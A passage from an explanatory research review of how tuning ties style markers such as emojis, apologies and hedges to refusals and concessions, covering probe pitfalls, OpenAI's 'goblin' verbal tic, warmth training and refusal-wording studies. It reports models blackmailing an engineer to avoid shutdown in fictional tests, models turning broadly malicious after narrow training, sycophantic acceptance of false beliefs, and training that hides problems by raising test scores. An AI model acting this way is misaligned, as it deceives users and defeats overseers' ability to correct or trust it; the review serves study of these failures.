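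Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change style features. The 9B model's mathematics score recovered to 19, but the 2B model's fell further, to 2. They suspect that the "style" features in the smaller model also serve other functions. Those features made up about half of all feature activity in the 2B model, compared with 16% to 21% in the 9B model.

Like the pooled tests of reward models, the study provides little evidence about coupling because it did not break down its results by speech act. The adapter strengthened the same five features most in three sample prompts for the 2B model, which were about Broadway actors, US state names and 1920s music. Those features included ones for legal terms and mathematical notation. This suggests a general change in style, but none of the three prompts called for an apology or a refusal.

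The labels provide a rough check for shared features, since a feature that covered both refusing and a style of wording should ideally have both labels. Judging by the counts, no feature in the 2B model had both, and only two in the 9B model did. However, a short description may mention only one of the things a feature responds to, so the labels could easily miss a shared feature.

Removing both categories from the 9B model raised the loss by 1.64, while the increases from removing each one separately add up to 0.96. The researchers see this as a sign that style and alignment features depend on each other. The difference could also arise because the loss does not rise in proportion to the damage.

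### Why a probe may only read the emoji

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 apologies and 1,000 other replies, and most of the apologies contain an emoji. The probe can score well by detecting emojis rather than apologies.

A common way to find a direction shows how this happens. The researcher takes the average activation for apologies and subtracts the average for other replies. As a simplification, suppose an apology always adds the same list of numbers, **a**, to the activation, and an emoji always adds another list, **e**. If a share p of the apologies and a share q of the other replies contain an emoji, then:

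direction found = **a** + (p − q)**e**

If emojis appear in 80% of the apologies and 10% of the other replies, the direction is **a** + 0.7**e**, which is partly an emoji detector. If the shares are equal, the emoji term disappears. The word "sorry" causes a bigger problem because it appears in most apologies and few other replies, so the difference in shares, p − q, could be close to 1.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes a way to build such directions automatically and lists this problem among the method's failures. When two lists of examples differ in surface form, the direction captures that difference.

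To remove the emoji's influence, the researcher has to delete it from the text and run the model again. Ignoring the activations on the emoji itself is not enough, because the activations on later tokens also carry information about earlier ones.

A probe can be accurate even if the model makes little use of what it detects. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this in a simulation with two known properties. A probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network had about 100 units. Yet the two properties accounted for only about 20% of the variation in that network's activations, compared with 99% in one trained network. None of the paper's experiments involve chatbots (those beyond the simulation use image models), but the warning about accuracy applies to any probe. A probe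 can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that a simple probe cannot read (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

Small samples are another danger, as Aamir and Adil (2026) found in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They looked for a direction that would predict whether a chat model was about to abandon a correct answer because the user had challenged it. They scored each direction by the chance that it ranks a random reply that gives in above a random reply that holds firm, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

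In a pilot with 52 examples, the direction scored 0.81. But each activation contained 1,536 numbers, enough to separate 52 examples under almost any labels, and the score was only 0.53 on questions left out of the training. With more data, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 for a Qwen model and 0.55 for a Llama model. The researchers had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a useful direction, and randomly shuffled labels could produce scores almost as high as the ones they found. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had challenged the model at all, so it could find a direction when a clear one existed.

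Aamir and Adil read the activations only at the last token before the reply, and their models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A direction for conceding might exist at other tokens or in larger models. Researchers have identified an internal direction that affects whether a model refuses.

A probe can detect a behavior from a direction even when changing that direction does not change the behavior. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find where models represent giving in to a user, then altered the directions the probes had found. According to Aamir and Adil's summary, probes could detect the behavior in several parts of the model, but altering the directions changed it only in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

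### A two-way test for apologies and emojis

Researchers could combine probes and ablations to find out which arrangement a model has:

1. They collect equal numbers of apologies and other replies, with emojis in the same share of each, and match them for topic, length and tone. Some apologies avoid "sorry" ("That was my mistake"), while an equal share of the other replies contain it in expressions of sympathy or quotations.
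2. They delete the emojis, run the texts through the model and train a probe to detect apologies.
3. They train another probe to predict, just before the point where an emoji could appear, whether the model is about to write one. Apologies make up the same share of both classes, so this probe cannot succeed by detecting apologies.
4. They test both probes on new situations, for example by training on late parcels and testing on arithmetic errors. As control tasks, they repeat the training with shuffled labels, which should fail, and with an obvious property such as whether the user complained, which should succeed.
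5. They erase each direction in turn and measure the other behavior.

Erasing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. If h is the activation and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

h − (h · u)u

In the last step, researchers should supply the apology ("I'm sorry, I read the Sunday timetable"), erase the apology direction while the model reads that text, and check how likely an emoji is to come next. If they erased the direction before the model started its reply, it might not apologize at all, and any emojis would disappear with the apology under all three arrangements. To test the opposite effect, they should erase the emoji direction before the reply and count how often the model apologizes for a real mistake.

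| Arrangement inside the model | Emojis after erasing the apology direction | Apologies after erasing the emoji direction |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | Rarer | Rarer |
| Two linked features | Rarer | Unchanged |
| Word-level habit | Unchanged | Unchanged |

This design also lets researchers see a change from 2% to 0.2% without generating thousands of replies, because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token.

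If the erasure changes nothing, it may have been incomplete. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe still detects apologies, the model still has the information in some other form. If the emoji is tied to the words "I'm sorry" rather than to apologizing, it should disappear when "That was my mistake" replaces them but remain when "I'm sorry" expresses sympathy.

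If emojis become rarer after the apology direction is erased, the erasure could have damaged the model in general. Researchers should therefore also erase random directions of the same size and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. The mathematics scores in Ferrao and colleagues' study show how much damage an average loss can hide. Emojis should also still appear in birthday greetings after the apology direction is erased.

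To find out whether tuning created the link between apologies and emojis, researchers would have to erase the apology direction in the base model as well as the chat model. If tuning strengthened the link, the erasure should lower the log-odds of an emoji more in the chat model. The result may depend on whether the base model receives template tokens or plain speaker labels, because many chat-only features are active on template tokens.

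### Experiments that come close

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran much of this test on praise and agreement. Praise such as "You are brilliant" is a reasonable stand-in for an emoji because it resembles a stock phrase, and agreeing with a claim is a reasonable stand-in for an apology because both are speech acts.

The test used simple questions in which a user states an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. Whether the user was right varied independently of whether the reply contained praise, so neither could serve as a clue to the other. The examples used many different wordings and included neutral phrases that resembled praise, such as "perfectly adequate", to keep the praise direction from merely detecting certain words.

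The praise direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false ones. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two agreement directions were almost identical, but by layer 25 they had almost nothing in common. Whether two behaviors appear to share a direction can therefore depend on the layer.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened each direction while the model wrote. In the same Qwen model, strengthening the direction for agreement with false claims changed how often the model agreed with them by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behavior averaged 1.0 point. The separation was weaker in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behavior by 7.9 points.

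They also erased each behavior's directions and found that the other behaviors remained detectable. This adds only limited evidence, because erasing one direction cannot affect a score measured at right angles to it. The steering results are better evidence because they are based on what the model writes.

The experiment shows that models can represent agreement and praise separately. If apologies and emojis are similar, models do not represent both with a single feature. The researchers themselves added the praise to the replies, equally often after true and false claims, so the experiment does not show whether tuning has made a model praise people more when it agrees with them. They did not report a comparison with base models.

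Other work on sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, suggests that the representations of apologies and emojis may be partly shared and partly separate. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests whether representations are shared by training a probe on one kind of sycophancy, such as giving in on facts, and trying it on another, such as giving in on opinions. A large drop in accuracy would indicate separate representations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that the kinds of sycophancy it studied share one dominant direction and differ along weaker ones. If apologies and emojis have a similar structure, erasing only the strongest direction would make them look like a single feature, so researchers would need to erase the weaker directions too.

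There is already evidence that hedging has a separate internal feature. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that this direction correlates only moderately with how uncertain the model is. Adjusting it reduced confident false statements in short answers by about 30%. Researchers could study the link between hedges and refusals by measuring whether this direction is more active in refusals than in ordinary answers, and whether tuning widens the difference.

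## When a rewarded style spreads to other contexts, 2025 to 2026

If a developer rewards emojis only in apologies, they could still start appearing in other replies. The best-documented case of a style spreading this way involves goblins rather than emojis or apologies.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. The model used the words in metaphors that were harmless individually, and the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

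A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and a second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in replies from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt with instructions to be an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

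Goblins were about 78 times as common per response with the nerdy personality as without it. Some of this difference could come from the users, since people who pick a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games. The prompt probably accounts for some of it too, because it would encourage playful metaphors even in a model that had never been rewarded for them.

To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI looked at replies generated during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that score highly. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

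The compared replies were to the same task, so questions about fantasy games cannot explain the result. The replies with goblins may still have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness, rather than the word itself, may have raised the reward. The model could have learned to use the word either way.

The reward explained why goblins became more common in Nerdy replies, but not why they also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Only replies with the prompt could earn the reward, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. The company concluded that the goblins in other replies had probably come from the Nerdy training.

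This is good evidence that a style rewarded in one condition can spread beyond it. The evidence would be stronger if the company had also reported a training run without the Nerdy reward, because another reward could have encouraged goblins in both conditions. The audit makes that less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out.

The condition in the goblin case was also a personality, which a system prompt sets at the start for the whole conversation. An apology is a speech act that may last only one sentence, and the model has to infer when one is due. Emojis rewarded in apologies might therefore spread more or less than the goblins did.

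### Why a spreading habit may not raise the coupling score

The equal rise matters for measuring coupling because doubling a rare word's rate adds about the same amount to its log-odds whatever the starting rate. If use of "goblin" grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, the gap in log-odds between the two conditions hardly changed. The reward applied to only one condition, but its effect resembled a bonus applied equally to both.

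Most of the 78-fold difference therefore probably existed before the training that the company tracked. The Nerdy prompt and the people who chose it are more likely than the reward to have caused the concentration.

The same reasoning applies to emojis in apologies. Let g be the rise in the log-odds of an emoji in apologies, where it earns a reward, and let t be the share of that rise that also appears in other turns. Then:

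new coupling score = old coupling score + (1 − t)g

The table uses the hypothetical model from earlier, which puts emojis in 2% of its apologies and 0.2% of its other turns. Rewarding emojis in apologies raises their log-odds there by 3.

| Share of the rise that spreads (t) | Emojis in apologies | Emojis in other turns | Coupling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.2% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.9% | 3.8 |
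| 1 | 29% | 3.9% | 2.3 |

If the emoji habit spreads completely to other contexts, the score stays at its original 2.3, even though the developer rewarded emojis only in apologies. A coupling grows only to the extent that the rewarded style stays in the context where it was rewarded.

In 2021, Ung and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to take criticism. This raised the log-odds of "sorry" by about 5.8 after complaints and by about 0.3 in ordinary chat, so t was about 0.05, compared with close to 1 for the goblins.

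The ordinary conversations in Ung and colleagues' training data may explain much of this contrast. OpenAI's account mentions nothing in the original training that discouraged goblins outside the Nerdy personality. The comparison is loose, because Ung and colleagues used supervised examples while OpenAI used rewards, and because "sorry" serves a clear purpose after a complaint. Still, it suggests that developers who want to confine a style to one context should also train the model on contexts where the style doesn't belong.

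### How the goblins reached the next model

Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for later training, and OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop that strengthens a rewarded habit. Playful replies earn high scores, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in its training replies. When some of those replies become examples for supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to use the word by imitating them, even if the original reward is gone.

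The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. A wider search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Reusing replies as supervised training data makes the evidence for transfer harder to interpret. A reply first written under the Nerdy prompt could be reused without that prompt. The model would then be trained directly to mention goblins in ordinary conversations, so its later mentions there would not be evidence of transfer. The company does not say whether the reused replies kept their prompts, so the rise in goblin mentions it tracked during training is better evidence of transfer than GPT-5.5's goblins are.

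OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.4's thinking version mentioned goblins less often once users could no longer select the personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

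Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it. The instruction does not change the model's parameters, and the post includes a command for running Codex without it. Copilot's users had tried something similar by asking it to avoid emojis. OpenAI gives no figures for how well its instruction worked.

### Training a warmer style changes what a model does

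Training a style can spread one marker to more contexts, as happened with the goblins, and it can also change which speech acts a model performs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five chat models to sound warmer and found that the models became less likely to correct users' mistakes.

The three Oxford researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, which contained 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", without changing its facts. They told it to use empathy, reassurance and informal language, but no emojis. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the new replies.

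To check that the training had worked, the researchers measured how much more probable a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". All five models became warmer, mostly during the first two passes through the data. They used the versions from the end of the second pass.

The researchers tested each model before and after the training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. In some tests they added a personal remark to the question, such as an expression of sadness, or a wrong guess ("I think the answer is London"). GPT-4o graded the answers, and they checked a sample of its grades against human judgments.

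| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.8 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The increase in error rate given in the abstract, 10 to 30 percentage points, fits the harder conditions better than the average. Another estimate in the paper is a 7.4-point rise on questions with nothing added. That is still large, because the original models got only 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

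Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length.

In the most useful control, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the same conversations to be cold and direct, then trained two of the models on them. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So the extra errors came from something about the warm replies, not from the conversations or from fine-tuning itself.

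Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. A model can therefore become worse at telling users they are wrong without refusing harmful requests less often.

Even so, warmth involved more than style markers, because the instructions to GPT-4o included validating the user's feelings, which is itself a speech act. The experiment shows that training a model to talk in a certain manner can change how it handles false beliefs, but it does not show that adding emojis or stock phrases alone would do so. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that an assistant can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim, so counting its phrases cannot show whether it gives in to users.

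One of the published examples does include an apology. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm version of Mistral Small began, "I'm sorry for the mix-up earlier. You're absolutely right", although the question as printed contains no complaint or correction. The model then wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded Alex Salmond after Salmond resigned.

The researchers' sampling method could have encouraged this. They sorted the conversations into six types and sampled equally from each. A program labeled conversations as "refusal" if they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", so that type would also have included ChatGPT's apologies for mistakes. The training data may therefore have contained an unusually large share of apologies. The paper does not count how often the models apologized before and after training. The cold models were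 trained on the same conversations, so comparing their needless apologies with those of the warm models would show whether warmth mattered.

All five models are now old. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest ones.

### A spreading habit or an inferred character

One explanation is that habits spread because a model uses the same parameters in different contexts. Training that makes goblins more likely in a Nerdy reply adjusts parameters that the model also uses in other replies, so goblins become more likely there too. OpenAI comes close to this view when it says that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit will stay in the condition that produced it, but the company does not identify a mechanism inside the model.

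Another explanation is that the model infers a character from the style and then plays it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and credit it to many earlier writers. They argue that a base model learns to imitate all sorts of people and fictional characters, and that later training refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example then serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply makes the model more inclined to portray the sort of character who would give it.

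The explanations are compatible, since a model must also store its idea of a character in its parameters. But a spreading habit should produce the same behavior in new contexts, while an inferred character should also produce other behavior that the same person would be likely to show.

Narrow training can also produce behavior quite different from what was trained. Marks and colleagues describe a model that expressed a desire to harm people after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Another model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. These results make sense if the first model had inferred that the Assistant was malicious and the second that it lived in the past. Neither looks like a habit spreading to a new context.

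The warmth results also fit this explanation. The rewritten replies kept their original content, so they should not have taught the models to accept false claims. But a close friend might let a mistake pass, especially when the other person is sad, and sadness produced one of the largest increases in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also found a weaker, less consistent effect when they only asked two of the original models to be warm. A request does not change a model's parameters, so those models must already have associated warmth with going along with mistakes.

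Some of this could still come from a habit of opening warmly. In the published examples, warm models start with lines such as "I totally get where you're coming from!" A model may then agree with the user because agreement usually follows such words. Researchers could test this by starting a reply with the warm opening and having a model from before warmth training continue it. If errors rose as much as they did after warmth training, the opening words would be enough to explain the change.

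The goblins are harder to explain in terms of character because of inoculation prompting, a technique that Marks and colleagues cite in favor of their view. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues argue that the code was no longer a sign of bad character because the user had requested it.

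The Nerdy prompt should have worked in much the same way. It included an instruction to use playful language, so a goblin in a Nerdy reply is weak evidence of how the Assistant talks when nobody has asked it to be playful. But the goblin habit grew by nearly the same proportion everywhere, whereas it should have stayed mostly within the Nerdy personality if the model were only inferring things about a character.

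The character explanation could still hold, because the prompt never mentioned creatures and the model may have learned to portray the Assistant as fond of them in general. The mentions of raccoons, trolls and pigeons fit that explanation, but they also fit a habit that spread from one word to others with similar uses. It would help to know whether replies without the Nerdy prompt also gained jokes, or enthusiasm for philosophy and the scientific method, which the prompt did ask for, but OpenAI reports counts only for creature words.

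Another case looks even more like a habit. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, but answered that the equation was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. It is hard to think of a character who would behave this way, but they suggest that the model was trying to portray someone both knowledgeable and inclined to say no, and did it badly. If the model can also portray a character badly, the character explanation can fit almost any mistake.

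The example also resembles Copilot's trouble with emojis, except that Haiku's apology did not repeat the mistake.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Evidence from inside models gives the character explanation some support. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues of versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. The study found a feature that had become more active and controlled much of the bad behavior. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened something the model already used to represent such characters.

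The same post describes work by Lu and colleagues, who found an internal direction that separates assistant-like characters from others. The direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a chat model away from the assistant end of this direction, after which it behaved less like an assistant. This could help explain why warm models made more errors with sad users, but nobody seems to have measured the direction in those models.

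Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided. Features that a model already had before tuning may be easier to interpret than features that tuning created. If so, researchers will tend to find familiar characters even when something else also shapes the behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their explanation covers.

None of this research tested emojis. The goblin investigation tracked only words, and the warmth experiment excluded emojis from its rewritten replies. The LessWrong comment that blamed Bing Chat's moodiness on its emojis was an early character explanation. To test that idea, researchers could add emojis to a model's training examples, change nothing else, and see whether the model becomes moodier or more willing to accept false claims.

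### When training stays narrow

Trained behavior often fails to spread even when developers want it to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one test, models acting as agents that could send emails learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and some blackmailed him.

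Anthropic's researchers traced the problem largely to gaps in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but the good behavior did not carry over reliably once a model had tools and could act on its own.

The first and most obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. The assistant did not take the unethical option in any of them, but this training reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

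But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations. The researchers warn that such training can hide a problem by improving the scores that would have revealed it.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on something quite different: conversations they created in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had, and the data gave the best overall result in an older version of the company's audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

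Small differences in context also affected where trained behavior appeared. When the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the users' requests stayed the same. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Ung and colleagues had seen a similar problem when one of their models treated a missing persona as a cue to apologize.

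These experiments measured conduct, which may spread less easily than a word does. A mention of goblins can fit into almost any answer, while declining to blackmail someone matters only in rare situations that the model must first recognize. The results therefore do not predict whether a model rewarded for using emojis in apologies would also use them elsewhere. They do show that how far a habit spreads depends heavily on the examples developers choose, so it is not safe to assume either that it will spread widely or that it will stay in one context.

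They also count somewhat against the character explanation. Ten thousand examples of an assistant passing up an unethical advantage should have suggested an ethical character, yet the effect was small. A plausible reason is that an assistant that ignores a temptation may not have noticed it, whereas one that explains why blackmail is wrong has shown what it values. The success of the advice data supports this. But the character explanation would be useful for emojis or apologies only if it could predict in advance which styles a model will treat as signs of character.

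Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also helped write the paper on persona selection. If training reliably refined a single character, changing that character should affect behavior in many contexts, so his later assessment suggests that a model can learn how to act in one setting without treating that behavior as a fact about who the Assistant is.

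## Apologies separate from refusals and concessions, 2026

In early 2024, chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the two companies' newer models did so in 4% or fewer. But in a test of 14 chat models, they still apologized in about a third of their replies to users who disagreed with them, and most of those replies kept the original answer.

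### How researchers coded the refusals

The figures on refusals come from Li and colleagues, who sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models from six developers. Four of the models can also reason at length before answering. The researchers tested those four with and without this reasoning and counted each version separately, for a total of 16. They took 132 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, defamation and risky professional advice.

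The coding scheme has three layers:

1. Coders decide whether the reply delivers what the user asked for, fully, partly or not at all. Only replies that deliver none of it count as refusals and go on to the next layers.
2. They record the main reason the reply gives. It may cite ethics, the model's own rules or a lack of ability, or it may give no reason.
3. They record the wording. A refusal can be explicit ("I can't help with that") or implied, and it can come with extras such as an apology, a hedge, criticism of the request or an offer of other help.

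Two of the researchers coded 100 replies independently. They agreed on every label in the first two layers and on every apology. GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 replies. It matched the final human labels on apologies in 97% of refusals, but it matched them only 81% of the time on whether a reply presented some alternative as morally better. The apology counts are therefore among the most reliable in the study.

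However, the apology label is broad, covering "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid that" as well as "I'm sorry". One of the examples given to GPT-5.5 applies it to "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling", which is sympathy. A high rate could therefore reflect several habits, but a rate near zero means a model rarely used any of these phrases.

### Refusals without apologies

The table shows how often three of these extras appeared in each model's refusals, with reasoning mode off where a model had one.

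| Model | Apology or regret | Criticism of the request | Offer of other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 78% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 82% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 91% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 78% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 10% | 40% |
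| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 72% | 52% |

Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from early 2024, outside the main group. Like GPT-4o, it apologized in more than 90% of its refusals.

GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." This is almost exactly the plain refusal that OpenAI specified in its GPT-4 rubric and later reward rules. GPT-5.3, by contrast, gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals and usually offered to help with something else.

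Models refuse different requests, which could distort a comparison of their refusals, but this can't explain the drop in apologies between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. GPT-4o refused 157 of the 200 requests and GPT-5.3 refused 175, so both refused at least 132 of the same requests. GPT-4o must have apologized in more than 120 of those, while GPT-5.3 apologized only about seven times in the whole test.

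Moral criticism became more common in OpenAI's models as apologies became rarer, but one change can happen without the other. Claude Opus 3 already criticized requests heavily while apologizing in nearly every refusal, and Llama 3.1 did little of either. Criticism may also do harm where an apology or sympathy would help. Models were more sympathetic when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm than in other refusals, yet about 40% of these refusals still described what the user wanted as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude towards people at risk of self-harm.

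The researchers repeated the test in August 2026 with 262 requests, about half of them new. The rates for the extras differed from the first round by only 3.4 percentage points on average. The repeat covered 13 of the 16 model versions. GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were no longer available, so some of the evidence for the decline in apologies comes only from the first round.

### No hedges in 2,461 refusals

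People often hedge when they refuse, but GPT-5.5 did not find a single hedge in the 2,461 refusals it coded.

The check against human coders is less reassuring for hedges than for apologies. Neither the human coders nor GPT-5.5 found any hedges in the 77 refusals the humans coded, so the check shows that GPT-5.5 did not mark hedges where there were none, but not that it would detect a real one. GPT-5.5 did have an example of a hedge, in which an older model said it was "not sure I can answer" a question. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, marked one hedge in 75 refusals that GPT-5.5 had coded as having none. The count may have missed a few hedges, but they can't have been common.

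These models show no sign that hedges have become more closely tied to refusing, which could have happened if reward models penalized hedges only in answers. Hedges may even be rarer in their refusals than in their other turns. If they hedged 1% of their ordinary answers, an invented figure, the coupling score would be about −3.9, after adding half a count to avoid an infinite result. It is unknown whether tuning caused the low rate of hedging in refusals, because nobody has measured how often the base models hedge when they refuse.

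### Why the tie between "sorry" and refusing depends on training

Human habits alone don't explain why models apologize in refusals. If they did, the rate of apology should change slowly and be similar in models that learned from similar text. But between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, the odds of an apology in a refusal fell by a factor of nearly 400, and people did not stop saying sorry at anything like that rate. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, as GPT-4o did, but never apologized in its refusals. Its 8B version typically wrote "I can't fulfill that request."

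The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters apologized in 14% of its refusals, while the one with 32 billion apologized in 61%. Turning on reasoning mode barely changed these rates, to 17% and 62%, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Size alone is also a poor explanation, since both sizes of Llama 3.1 had a rate of zero. The difference probably comes from how Alibaba trained the two Qwen models, but the study doesn't identify what in the training caused it.

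These comparisons show that developers can produce models that refuse with or without an apology. They do not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the original training, because Li and colleagues tested no base models. A newer chat model may have a new base model, trained on new text, as well as new tuning.

The study also can't provide a coupling score, because the researchers recorded apologies only in refusals. Still, the tie between "sorry" and refusing has almost certainly weakened. For it to have stayed just as close, apologies in other turns would also have had to decline enormously. If GPT-4o apologized in 2% of its other turns, GPT-5.3 would have to do so in about 1 in 18,000. Such a decline is very unlikely, since other recent models still apologize readily when users complain.

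### Possible causes of the decline

Li and colleagues leave open whether developers removed the apologies on purpose or as a side effect of other training. They tested the models through an API, so instructions built into consumer apps such as ChatGPT are unlikely to be the cause.

One possible cause is a change in what OpenAI rewarded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method scores the model's reply instead of teaching the model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. It penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards helping the user, either directly or by pointing them to something safer. The paper's conclusion reports fewer flat refusals and more redirections and partial answers, but does not mention apologies.

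A short apologetic refusal would earn little credit for helpfulness under this method, so GPT-4o's stock sentence might have disappeared even if no one objected to the word "sorry". The timing partly fits this explanation. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of refusals that offered some safer help rose from 7% to 66%, while the share with apologies fell from 94% to 40%. But in GPT-5.3 the share with safer help fell back to 39%, and apologies still became rarer. If safer help had simply replaced apologies, some apologies should have returned.

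OpenAI may also have stopped rewarding the apology. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the prescribed apologetic style disappeared when the reward left out their refusal rules, so OpenAI might have only needed to drop a rule, not penalize apologies. Neither explanation accounts for Anthropic's models, which dropped the apology over the same two years. The companies may have responded to similar user complaints, or reached the same result for different reasons.

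A developer could settle the question by tuning three copies of one model, one with the older reward rules, one with the same rules without the apology, and one with the newer reward for safe help.

### Apologizing without changing the answer

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's apology means that it agrees with a user who says its answer is wrong.

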